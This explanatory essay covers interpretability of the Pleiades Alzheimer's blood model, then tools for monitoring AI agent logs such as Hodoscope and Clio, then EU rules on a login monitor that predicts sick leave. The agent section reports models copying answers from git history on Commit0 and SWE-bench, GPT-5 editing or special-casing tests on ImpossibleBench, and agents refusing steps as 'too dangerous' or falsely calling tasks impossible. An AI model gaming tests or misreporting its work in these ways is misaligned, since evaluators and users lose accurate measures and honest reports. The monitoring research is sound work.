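Stripe's engineers can tell that an embedding improves a fraud model, but not which property of the payments is responsible. The developers of Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood, tried to find out what their model relied on. Pleiades classifies a single blood sample and does not follow a patient over time, so it is not a monitoring system. But its developers went further than the studies of SleepFM and of race in chest X-rays did. They found a cue inside the model that nobody had specified and traced it to a claim that a laboratory can test.

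The designers of conventional Alzheimer's blood tests choose what to measure. The first test cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in May 2025, measures the ratio of two proteins, and the agency had cleared three more tests by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). Pleiades instead receives millions of DNA fragments and a label for each person.

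### Three kinds of information in a scrap of DNA

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Most of it normally comes from white blood cells, but damaged tissues also add some. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) describes cell-free DNA as a possible way to study a living patient's brain without taking tissue from it.

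A fragment's sequence of DNA letters reveals little about which tissue it came from, because nearly all of a person's cells carry the same sequence. Its methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags called methyl groups that cells attach to some of the letters, is more informative because it differs between cell types.

The third kind of information is the fragment's length. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, with about 147 letters around each spool and about 20 more leading to the next. Enzymes cut most easily between spools, so the most common fragment length is about 167 letters. DNA fragments from tumours tend to be shorter, and researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains. Alzheimer's researchers had concentrated on methylation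 instead.

### How Pleiades classifies a sample

The company Prima Mente built Pleiades in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes training Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, without disease labels.

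The trained model can generate realistic fragments of cell-free DNA. To do this, it has to end each fragment at a realistic length, so training may well have rewarded it for tracking length, but nobody has tested this explanation.

For the Alzheimer's classifier, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Their samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments, or roughly 370 million per person. The classifier works as follows:

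1. Keep only the fragments from selected regions of the genome, where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.
2. Use Pleiades to convert each fragment into an embedding.
3. Combine the embeddings from each region into one.
4. Combine the regions into a single embedding for the person, and predict from it whether the person has Alzheimer's.

The developers chose the regions for their methylation, the cue they expected to matter, but could not tell which cue the classifier used. The newsletter Decoding Bio reports in *BioByte 127* that Niki and colleagues found it hard to establish which biological mechanisms were behind the predictions.

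### Nine features that followed length

Prima Mente then worked with Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of neural networks. They published the results in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

The researchers first probed the embeddings of single fragments from the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well. As with the X-ray models, this showed what the embeddings contained but not what the classifier used.

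They next trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each embedding into a small number of parts:

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here z is the embedding and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f is how strongly that direction is present in a given fragment. Training makes the sum match z as closely as possible while keeping most of the f values at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature. The features aren't named beforehand, so researchers have to infer what each one responds to from the fragments that activate it.

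The researchers used gradient attribution to find out which features affected the diagnosis. This method estimates how much the classifier's score depends on each feature. A common version multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 that raises the score by 0.6 per unit contributes 1.2. A feature with a strength of 3 that raises the score by 0.05 per unit contributes 0.15, one-eighth as much.

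Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

They also plotted the embeddings in three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. They measured how sharply the curve bent and took unusual points as a sign that the model represents some lengths more precisely than others. Some of these points, such as those at 147 and 167 letters, matched known biology. The curve analysis is weaker evidence because other points matched nothing known. The researchers also describe 167 inconsistently, in one passage as a place where the curve bends least and in another as a peak of curvature.

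### Eleven measurements, tested on 25 people

If fragment length carries the signal, a much simpler model should be able to use it. The researchers calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a spool, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the measurements it chose in at least 90 of them. The eleven that remained became the inputs to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

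Resampling the same 81 people offers limited protection against luck. If all 2,478 measurements were useless and unrelated to one another, the best would still separate 40 patients from 41 controls with an AUROC of about 0.72. A measurement that fits this group by chance will also tend to do well in resamples of it. The important test is therefore on other people, and the researchers used 25 from OPTIMA, another Oxford project on memory and ageing. They built classifiers from two other kinds of information in the same way:

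| Inputs | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because 25 people give very few comparisons. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.08.

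Length scored 0.23 higher than methylation, but that gap is also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Both classifiers ranked the same people, so their errors may be related and the true probability could be different. Goodfire reports no direct test of the difference. Pleiades may still get something from methylation despite the low score for these summaries of it, since a large network may detect patterns that averages hide.

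The eleven measurements scored an AUROC of 0.78 on the 25 people in OPTIMA. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives the full 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC as 0.82, but that figure comes from the original preprint, which evaluated Pleiades on the 81-person group, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The trade publication GEN gives a "success rate" of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% with protein markers, but does not define success.

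### Tubes, delays and lunch

Fragment length also depends on how the blood is handled and sequenced. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), lists the type of collection tube, the delay before processing, freezing and thawing, and sequencing chemistry as factors. Eating also had a temporary effect in healthy people, whose share of short fragments had risen significantly half an hour after a meal and fallen back by two hours.

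Delays matter because white blood cells in the tube break open and release long pieces of DNA. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that, in 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in immediately processed plasma than in archived plasma. Sizes also differed between seven DNA extraction kits. Careful handling can prevent much of this variation, since three good collection protocols gave similar fragment lengths in 23 volunteers.

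Macías and colleagues found long DNA of this kind in about half of their samples from 35 Alzheimer's patients and 35 healthy controls. It made up 55% of the DNA from patients and 42% of the DNA from controls, a difference just short of statistical significance. The amount of long DNA was also correlated with the methylation they measured, so they adjusted for it. Handling can therefore distort methylation, the expected cue, as well as the unexpected one.

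This matters only if patients and controls went through different procedures. Suppose the patients gave blood at an afternoon clinic, soon after lunch, and the controls gave it at a research appointment before breakfast. A classifier could then separate the groups by whether they had recently eaten, and it would also work in the second study if that study recruited people in the same way.

As precautions, the researchers matched the training groups for age and sex and replaced each length measurement with its rank among the regions in the same person. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170, a delay that adds three letters to each leaves the ranks unchanged. But if it adds eight to the first region and one to each of the others, the first two swap places. Uneven changes are plausible because the researchers had picked these regions for how they differ between cell types,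 and DNA that leaks in the tube comes mainly from white blood cells.

The OPTIMA samples provide another check because, according to Goodfire, they differed from the training samples in participants' age, diagnostic method and possibly collection and sequencing. The final classifier also failed to separate people with Parkinson's disease from controls, with an AUROC of 0.51. If it had only learned that patients' blood is handled differently from volunteers' blood, it might have separated them, provided the Parkinson's samples came through similar clinics.

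These checks make a crude handling error less likely, but they don't replace a comparison of tubes, delays, mealtimes and recruitment sites between patients and controls. Goodfire and Prima Mente did not publish one, and they acknowledge that fragment length may be predictive because it correlates with confounders.

### Using length, predicting disease and explaining it

The evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length is good but indirect. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of small changes in a feature, and a feature that varies with length may also respond to something else. Liu and colleagues note that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones, so length and methylation are hard to separate.

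It would help to ablate the nine features and measure how far the full classifier's AUROC falls. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions removing the main signals to study weaker ones, but gives no figures. The researchers could also shorten the fragments in the input, leave the remaining methyl groups in place, and check whether the diagnosis changes.

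The simple classifier doesn't show whether Pleiades uses fragment length either, although its developers call it a distillation of Pleiades. Unlike the surrogate trees for intrusion detectors, it learned from the diagnoses, and the researchers don't report how often it agrees with the full model. Its success is evidence that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, whether or not Pleiades uses it.

That claim has preliminary support from one test on 25 people. Results from other groups are mixed. Macías and colleagues found almost the same median length in patients (167 letters) and controls (165). In an exploratory study described by Liu and colleagues, patients had significantly less DNA at two of the usual lengths, about 166 and 500 letters. Neither result reveals much about the eleven measurements, because ranking the regions within each person discards overall length and keeps only the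 differences between regions.

Nobody has shown that the cue reflects the biology of Alzheimer's. The researchers point out that many of the eleven measurements are counts of unusually short fragments, which fits the idea that diseased cells pack their DNA differently. Some of the regions also lie near genes with known or plausible links to the disease, but this is not very surprising because the developers chose regions relevant to Alzheimer's in the first place. Liu and colleagues warn that biological interpretations of fragment patterns may be overstated without independent evidence, such as measurements of the enzymes that cut DNA.

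A blood test could be useful without that explanation if it worked in large groups and laboratories handled every sample the same way. The explanation matters much more in the search for new drugs, which both companies hope the finding will help.

### Evidence from the companies involved

Nearly all of the evidence for the finding comes from two companies that benefit from it. Prima Mente is developing the test, and Goodfire presents the work on its website as a customer story, beside an invitation to other potential partners. Both are fairly open about the finding's limits. The research write-up calls it an early proof of concept, and the customer story says the results could lead to clinical use "if validated". The companies say experiments are under way and another publication will follow.

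As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. Decoding Bio and GEN both repeated the finding without adding data, and GEN wrote that Pleiades had "demonstrated" it. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, mentions neither Alzheimer's nor fragment length as a sign of disease.

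A larger test may come from SANDBOX, a clinical study that GEN says is using Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. Researchers could compare the sites to check whether the fragment patterns vary with the diagnosis or with the collection site. Outsiders would struggle to rebuild Pleiades because Prima Mente trained it on proprietary data. But any laboratory that has sequenced cell-free DNA from Alzheimer's patients and controls can measure the fragments and test the simpler claim.

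## Searching the logs of AI agents for behaviour nobody listed

Goodfire and Prima Mente searched a model's internals for a cue nobody had specified. Developers of AI agents now search the agents' logs for behaviour nobody thought to list, and they want the monitoring system to find things beyond its specification.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command, receives the result and chooses the next action. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what the log of such a session can contain: the agent's instructions, its replies and written reasoning, its commands and their output, and details such as times, error codes and test scores. If someone asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, the log may show it searching the code, opening a file, changing three lines and running the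 tests.

### Listed faults and unlisted ones

Most monitors of agent logs check for faults that someone has listed. Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere, call such a program a scanner. In their main example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. They read some of the logs and found that agents had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous".

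The researchers first built a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals worded differently. They then gave a language model definitions of four degrees of refusal. On the simpler question of whether an agent had refused at all, the model's answers matched the researchers' labels with an F1 of 0.998. But only by reading the logs did the researchers find agents that had given up while claiming the task was impossible, and they had to widen one of the definitions as a result.

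Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) call this supervised monitoring in *Hodoscope*. They propose complementing it with unsupervised monitoring, in which a program flags unusual patterns and a person decides whether any of them is a problem.

In one example, an agent that was supposed to fix a software fault ran the command "git log", which lists past changes to a program, and found the official fix there. Researchers showed this command to the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it as a problem once they explained that some agents copy the answer this way.

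This was a single case, and the explanation almost revealed the answer. A person who saw only that command might also have thought it routine. Zhong and colleagues claim only that language models can't be relied on to recognise a kind of misbehaviour they haven't been told about, not that the models will always miss it.

### From commands to a map

Their tool, Hodoscope, works as follows:

1. Split each session into single actions, and have a language model summarise what the agent did and why. The summary leaves out the names of files and programs, so that searching for a function looks the same in any project.
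2. Convert each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
3. Place the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, using a method called t-SNE that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the sessions into groups, such as one for each AI model, and estimate how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map. The estimate spreads each action into a small smooth hill, adds up the hills and divides by the number of actions, so that large and small groups are comparable.
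5. Subtract the average density of the other groups. Colour the map red where a group has more than the others and blue where it has less.

A reviewer then clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original commands. The calculation in the last step, for group g at point p, is:

Δ(g, p) = f(g, p) − [sum of f(h, p) over every other group h] ÷ (K − 1)

Here f is a group's density and K is the number of groups. Suppose three invented models have these densities at a point where the "git log" commands lie:

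| | Density | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.03 | +0.27 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Model C | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |

The map for Model A is red at this point even if "git log" is one of that model's most common commands, whereas DeepLog flags log entries that are unlikely given the ones before them. If Model B used the command as often as Model A, the difference for Model A would fall to 0.14. If all three models used it equally often, the difference would be zero and nothing would be red. The maps therefore don't show behaviour common to every group, however harmful, unless the reviewer adds another group to the comparison, such as an older model or the same model on different tasks.

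### A test with the answers left in

Hodoscope's main discovery came from Commit0, a test in which agents get a real program with most of its code removed and must rewrite the missing parts. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it. The map for one, MiniMax-M2.5, had a red cluster of commands that read the program's history. The test's designers had left that history in place, so the agent could find and copy the original code.

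The researchers reported the flaw, and OpenHands, which runs a public ranking based partly on Commit0, removed the history and ran the test again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
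| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong that MiniMax-M2.5 copied code. Its logs show the copying, and when it had to write the code itself, its score fell by more than half and it took nearly four times as long.

It is weaker for the other four. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while each of the others lost only two. Agents' results also vary from run to run. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) repeated an identical arithmetic test, and one model's answers changed between right and wrong on 8% of the questions. The table also covers only five of the 15 models, chosen because the repair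 had affected them, and some models would have scored lower on a second run by chance.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether Hodoscope could find two known problems. The first was in an evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software faults. An outdated setup had left the later fixes in the programs' history. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions involved "git log", the command that displays this history, but they formed an easily visible cluster on the map.

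The second was in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions and found separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to satisfy them, and keeping track of internal values for the same purpose. Two of the researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looks like. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

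### How much reading it saves

Hodoscope can also rank a group's actions for review. It repeatedly picks an action where the density difference is large and which lies far from those already picked. To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for clear cheating, such as editing a test file, and recorded how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first match. They also removed or replaced parts of the method:

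| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Widely spaced points, no densities | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Original commands, no summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper, older language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

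The full method reduced the effort by a factor of 6 on Commit0 and 23 on ImpossibleBench compared with random reading. On Commit0, this meant reading only five fewer actions, because about 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there exploited the history and a reader would probably have found one by checking a few at random. The count also excludes the work of choosing the right group and assumes that the reader will recognise the cheating.

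Hodoscope's central idea is to compare groups, but this made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where just 1.1% of actions matched the rule. Even there, results without the comparison varied widely between repetitions. On the other two tests, reading actions from the densest parts of the model's own map worked about as well as comparing groups.

Removing the summaries did the most harm on SWE-bench, where the method then did no better than random reading. Replacing the language models with cheaper ones from 2024 made little difference. HDBSCAN did worse than the full method on all three tests, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. They suggest that HDBSCAN could not distinguish one-off oddities from a habit concentrated in one group.

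The summaries can also omit the detail that would reveal misbehaviour. They are meant to use phrases such as "read lines from a source file", without file names. An agent that opened a file of answers could therefore get the same summary as one that opened an ordinary file, and its action would appear on the map among harmless ones. Readers could still click through to the original command, but nothing on the map would give them a reason to. Misbehaviour that occurs in only one session may also not form a visible cluster.

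A distinctive pattern may also be harmless, since one model may prefer a different way of finding bugs. Of the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's ranking, an average of 5.6 matched the rule for cheating on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. These figures understate how useful the list is, because the strict rules miss some cheating and the ranking is designed to move on to other patterns after the first. Still, a reviewer will probably have to dismiss many of the actions on it.

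### Teaching a scanner what people found

Once a person has recognised a pattern, a scanner can look for it. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of four language models that judged whole sessions. The original instructions already told the models to look for cheating and stated that editing tests was never acceptable.

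The examples helped the two weakest judges. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71. GPT-5.4-nano's score hardly changed, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.97 to 0.93. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest sessions, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those tricks.

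GPT-5.4-mini's good score without examples also qualifies the "git log" case, because a capable judge with general instructions can detect much of the cheating that people already know about. However, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a blog post by the tool's developers, argues that people should make the final decision on new kinds of cheating. In the developers' experience, language models too often accepted an agent's justification for what it had done.

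### Clio and its successors

Before Hodoscope, Anthropic had used a similar method on conversations. In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The system converts the answers into embeddings and sorts them into clusters with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A language model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

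People look through Clio's clusters for anything unexpected, so Clio doesn't need groups to compare. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing scanners, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

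In a test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to categorise, because the researchers generated each artificial one from a single topic. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads to investigate and warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

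Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. METR's study used sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. The results were sensitive to how the researchers worded their questions, and errors caused by the wording were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

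Other researchers have focused on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that the system can leak personal details despite its layers of protection. A 2026 audit found no violations, but the three researchers dispute that this settles the matter. *Urania* (2025) and *SHIP* (2026) describe systems that use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published results.

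Researchers have also applied the method to agent sessions. *TraceDance* (2026) describes using it to sort 20,000 of them by subject and type of task, although the 28 kinds of bad behaviour in its evaluation came from a predefined list.

Cost is a larger problem with agents than with conversations, because each session contains many actions. Hodoscope's analysis of 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million similar actions would cost roughly $3,000. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system that clusters embeddings of the steps themselves instead of summaries, and uses a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample. But Hodoscope did much worse on SWE-bench without summaries, and Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code make steps hard to cluster. Taxi can also run text searches, which would find every "git log" command at almost no cost, but only if somebody thought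 to look for it.

### Checking that a pattern is real

Zhong and colleagues point out that a red area on Hodoscope's map is not a statistical test. With many clusters and 15 models, some differences will arise by chance, just as some of Google's 50 million queries matched flu by luck. A simple precaution is to write down the pattern and then count how often it occurs in held-out sessions. Counting sessions is better than counting actions, because one agent may repeat the same command dozens of times.

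Researchers usually need a scanner to count a pattern across thousands of sessions, and they have to test the scanner. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the sessions it did not flag as well as those it did. Checking only the flagged sessions would show how many flags were right, but not how many cases the scanner missed. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 10,000 sessions, and readers confirm 80 of them. They then read 200 of the 9,900 unflagged sessions and find the behaviour in two. That 1% rate suggests that the scanner missed about 99 cases and caught only 45% of the total. The estimate is rough, because two cases in 200 are compatible with anything from about 12 to 350 missed cases.

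The people who label the sample should not know what the scanner decided or what the researchers hope to find. For behaviour that requires judgement, such as whether a reply is harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters. They also advise comparing the rate with a suitable baseline and looking for other evidence of the same behaviour. In the Commit0 case, MiniMax-M2.5's unusually short running times provided such evidence. Removing the history was a stronger check because it tested what happened when copying was no longer possible.

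Clusters named by a language model need particular care. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a fault even where there was none, so it advises adding a "nothing notable" option. The model's cluster names also tend to overstate harm, and agreeing with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but that check covered only topics, not judgements about behaviour. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

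A scanner may follow its rule correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Adeniji and colleagues gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. In one example, the calculator returned 29 instead of 30, and the model continued with 30 without using the calculator again. A scanner that looked for repeated calculations recorded that the model had not checked the result, although the model had evidently not relied on the wrong figure.

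The researchers measured how well the scanner's labels for such checking agreed with human judgements. The score was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Step limits caused a separate issue. One model failed to finish 10 of 30 problems and reached the step limit each time, so counting those runs as wrong answers would have understated its ability at arithmetic. Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with its evidence, any human corrections, whether the scanner's question applied to that session, and whether something had cut the session short.

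## What developers and regulators can require

Zhong and colleagues searched agents' logs for behaviour nobody had listed. A company can also discover by accident that a product it already sells can predict something it wasn't designed to predict.

Suppose a company sells employers a login monitor that scores each login for the risk that a thief is using the account. The monitor uses the time, the device, the number of failed attempts and the rhythm in which the person types the password. An engineer studying false alarms at one customer notices that many of them involve employees who later went on long sick leave. People who are falling ill may sleep badly, work odd hours and mistype their passwords, and a thief might also log in at odd hours and mistype the password.

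The company could respond in seven steps:

1. State the monitor's purpose and the inferences it must not make.
2. Measure how well a simple baseline predicts illness from metadata alone.
3. Probe the model for named attributes.
4. Repeat the tests on a later period and at another site.
5. Audit a random sample of cases the monitor did not flag.
6. Decide whether to remove, restrict or adopt the signal.
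7. Repeat the tests after each update.

### Writing down the purpose

The statement of purpose can be short: "The monitor uses login records to detect when someone other than the owner is using an account, so that the security team can investigate." Below it, the company lists forbidden inferences, such as illness, pregnancy, union membership and plans to resign. The company can list only the inferences it thinks of, and it might not have listed illness before the engineer studied the false alarms.

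The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. Predicting illness from security logs would fail on most of these, since employees expect the logs to be used to catch thieves, and a manager could use the predictions to deny someone a promotion. Scientific research generally counts as a compatible purpose if it has suitable safeguards.

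The AI Act also relies on written statements. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The engineer's discovery therefore doesn't change the monitor's intended purpose, but advertising it in a brochure would. Once the company knows that its scores predict sick leave, though, it should foresee that a personnel department might misuse them for that purpose.

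The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment. A monitor sold only to catch intruders probably isn't one of them. But anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. An employer that repurposed a monitor in this way could therefore take on the provider's legal duties.

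Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original company must then supply documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores this restriction may therefore not receive the warnings it needs.

### Inferences the AI Act bans at work

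Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines count typing style as biometric data, so the monitor's data on password-typing rhythm would probably qualify, though a list of login times probably would not.

Illness is not an emotion, and the guidelines do not count physical states such as fatigue and pain as emotions. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the medical exception does not extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. If much of the sick leave was due to burnout, it would be hard to tell whether the monitor had detected a physical state or an emotional one.

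The ban is particularly unclear for undesigned capabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it uncertain whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool for transcribing meetings. It also finds it unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting from facial expressions that someone will resign, while Freshfields reads the guidelines as including intentions. A model that predicted resignations from login times alone would probably fall outside the ban because it would use no biometric data.

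A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer certain sensitive characteristics. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs and sex life among them. This ban does not cover inferences about health, so the GDPR matters more for the login monitor.

Data protection authorities can act against a practice that no law specifically bans. In 2022 Hungary's authority used the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority did so without explicitly classifying the voice data as biometric.

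### Measuring what the monitor can predict

For the second step, the company takes the records of 10,000 employees at the first customer and checks who began long sick leave in the following six months. The monitor's score predicts this with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a baseline that uses only the number of logins per week and their usual hour. Anyone with an ordinary login log could therefore predict long sick leave almost as well, and removing the typing rhythm would probably achieve little.

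The baseline doesn't show which cues the monitor uses, and a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate what the monitor adds, as may have happened with SleepFM. The company also has to exclude logins from after an employee first reported sick, because by then the employer already knows about the illness.

In the third step, the company trains probes on the monitor's representation to predict sick leave, age and sex, and tests them on other employees. To find out whether the alerts depend on cues linked to illness, engineers also have to change the inputs, for example by shifting an employee's login times to the night or adding typing errors.

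The representation might also reveal pregnancy, but without pregnancy records the company can't check, and few employees would want it to start collecting them.

### When a prediction counts as health data

The GDPR prohibits processing health data and other sensitive categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or occupational medicine. The sick-leave records used as labels are health data. It is less clear whether a login score becomes health data because someone could infer illness from it.

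The EU Court of Justice took a broad view of inferred data in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official website published the declarations, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court ruled that publishing the name amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In C-21/23, a 2024 case, the Court treated online pharmacy orders as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer.

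The login monitor's weak predictions might therefore count as health data too. But neither case concerned a cue hidden in a machine-learning model, and a very broad reading would make almost any detailed log sensitive. Once the company knows about the link and uses the score to predict illness, however, it would struggle to argue that the score is not health data.

The company also needs health data to test for the problem. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the article, explains that the earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, although bias can also come from deployers and other systems. The article does not require the newly covered providers and deployers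 to look for bias.

A test of whether ill employees get more false alarms, and lose access to their accounts as a result, might well qualify, but a test of whether there is a market for an illness predictor would not. The company would also have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the test.

The article also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so a second employer would probably have to run the tests itself and share only the results. It requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends, so the company can't keep the labels to test the next update.

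### Another employer, and the people nobody flagged

In the fourth step, the AUROC for sick leave falls to 0.70 over the next six months at the first customer, and to 0.55 at a hospital where many people work nights. The monitor is still a concern because its scores reveal something about employees at the first customer, even though the drop at the hospital would be a serious failure if the company wanted to predict illness. A good result at a second site can also be misleading if both sites share the same quirk, such as a rule that unwell employees must work from home.

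The engineer had looked only at false alarms, so could not tell whether sick leave was less common among other employees. Suppose the monitor flagged 200 of the 10,000 employees, and 30 of those 200 (15%) went on long sick leave. In the fifth step, the company randomly samples 400 of the 9,800 employees the monitor did not flag and finds that 16 (4%) went on long sick leave.

The flagged employees were nearly four times as likely to go on sick leave, so the link is probably real. But 392 unflagged employees (4%) also went on leave, so flags preceded only 30 of about 422 cases, or 7%. A manager who treated a flag as a sign of illness would miss most cases and be wrong about 85% of the people flagged.

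The sample must be random, because reviewers who choose their own cases tend to find what they already suspect. It can still miss rare problems. If a problem affects a share p of unflagged people, the chance that a sample of n contains no case is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

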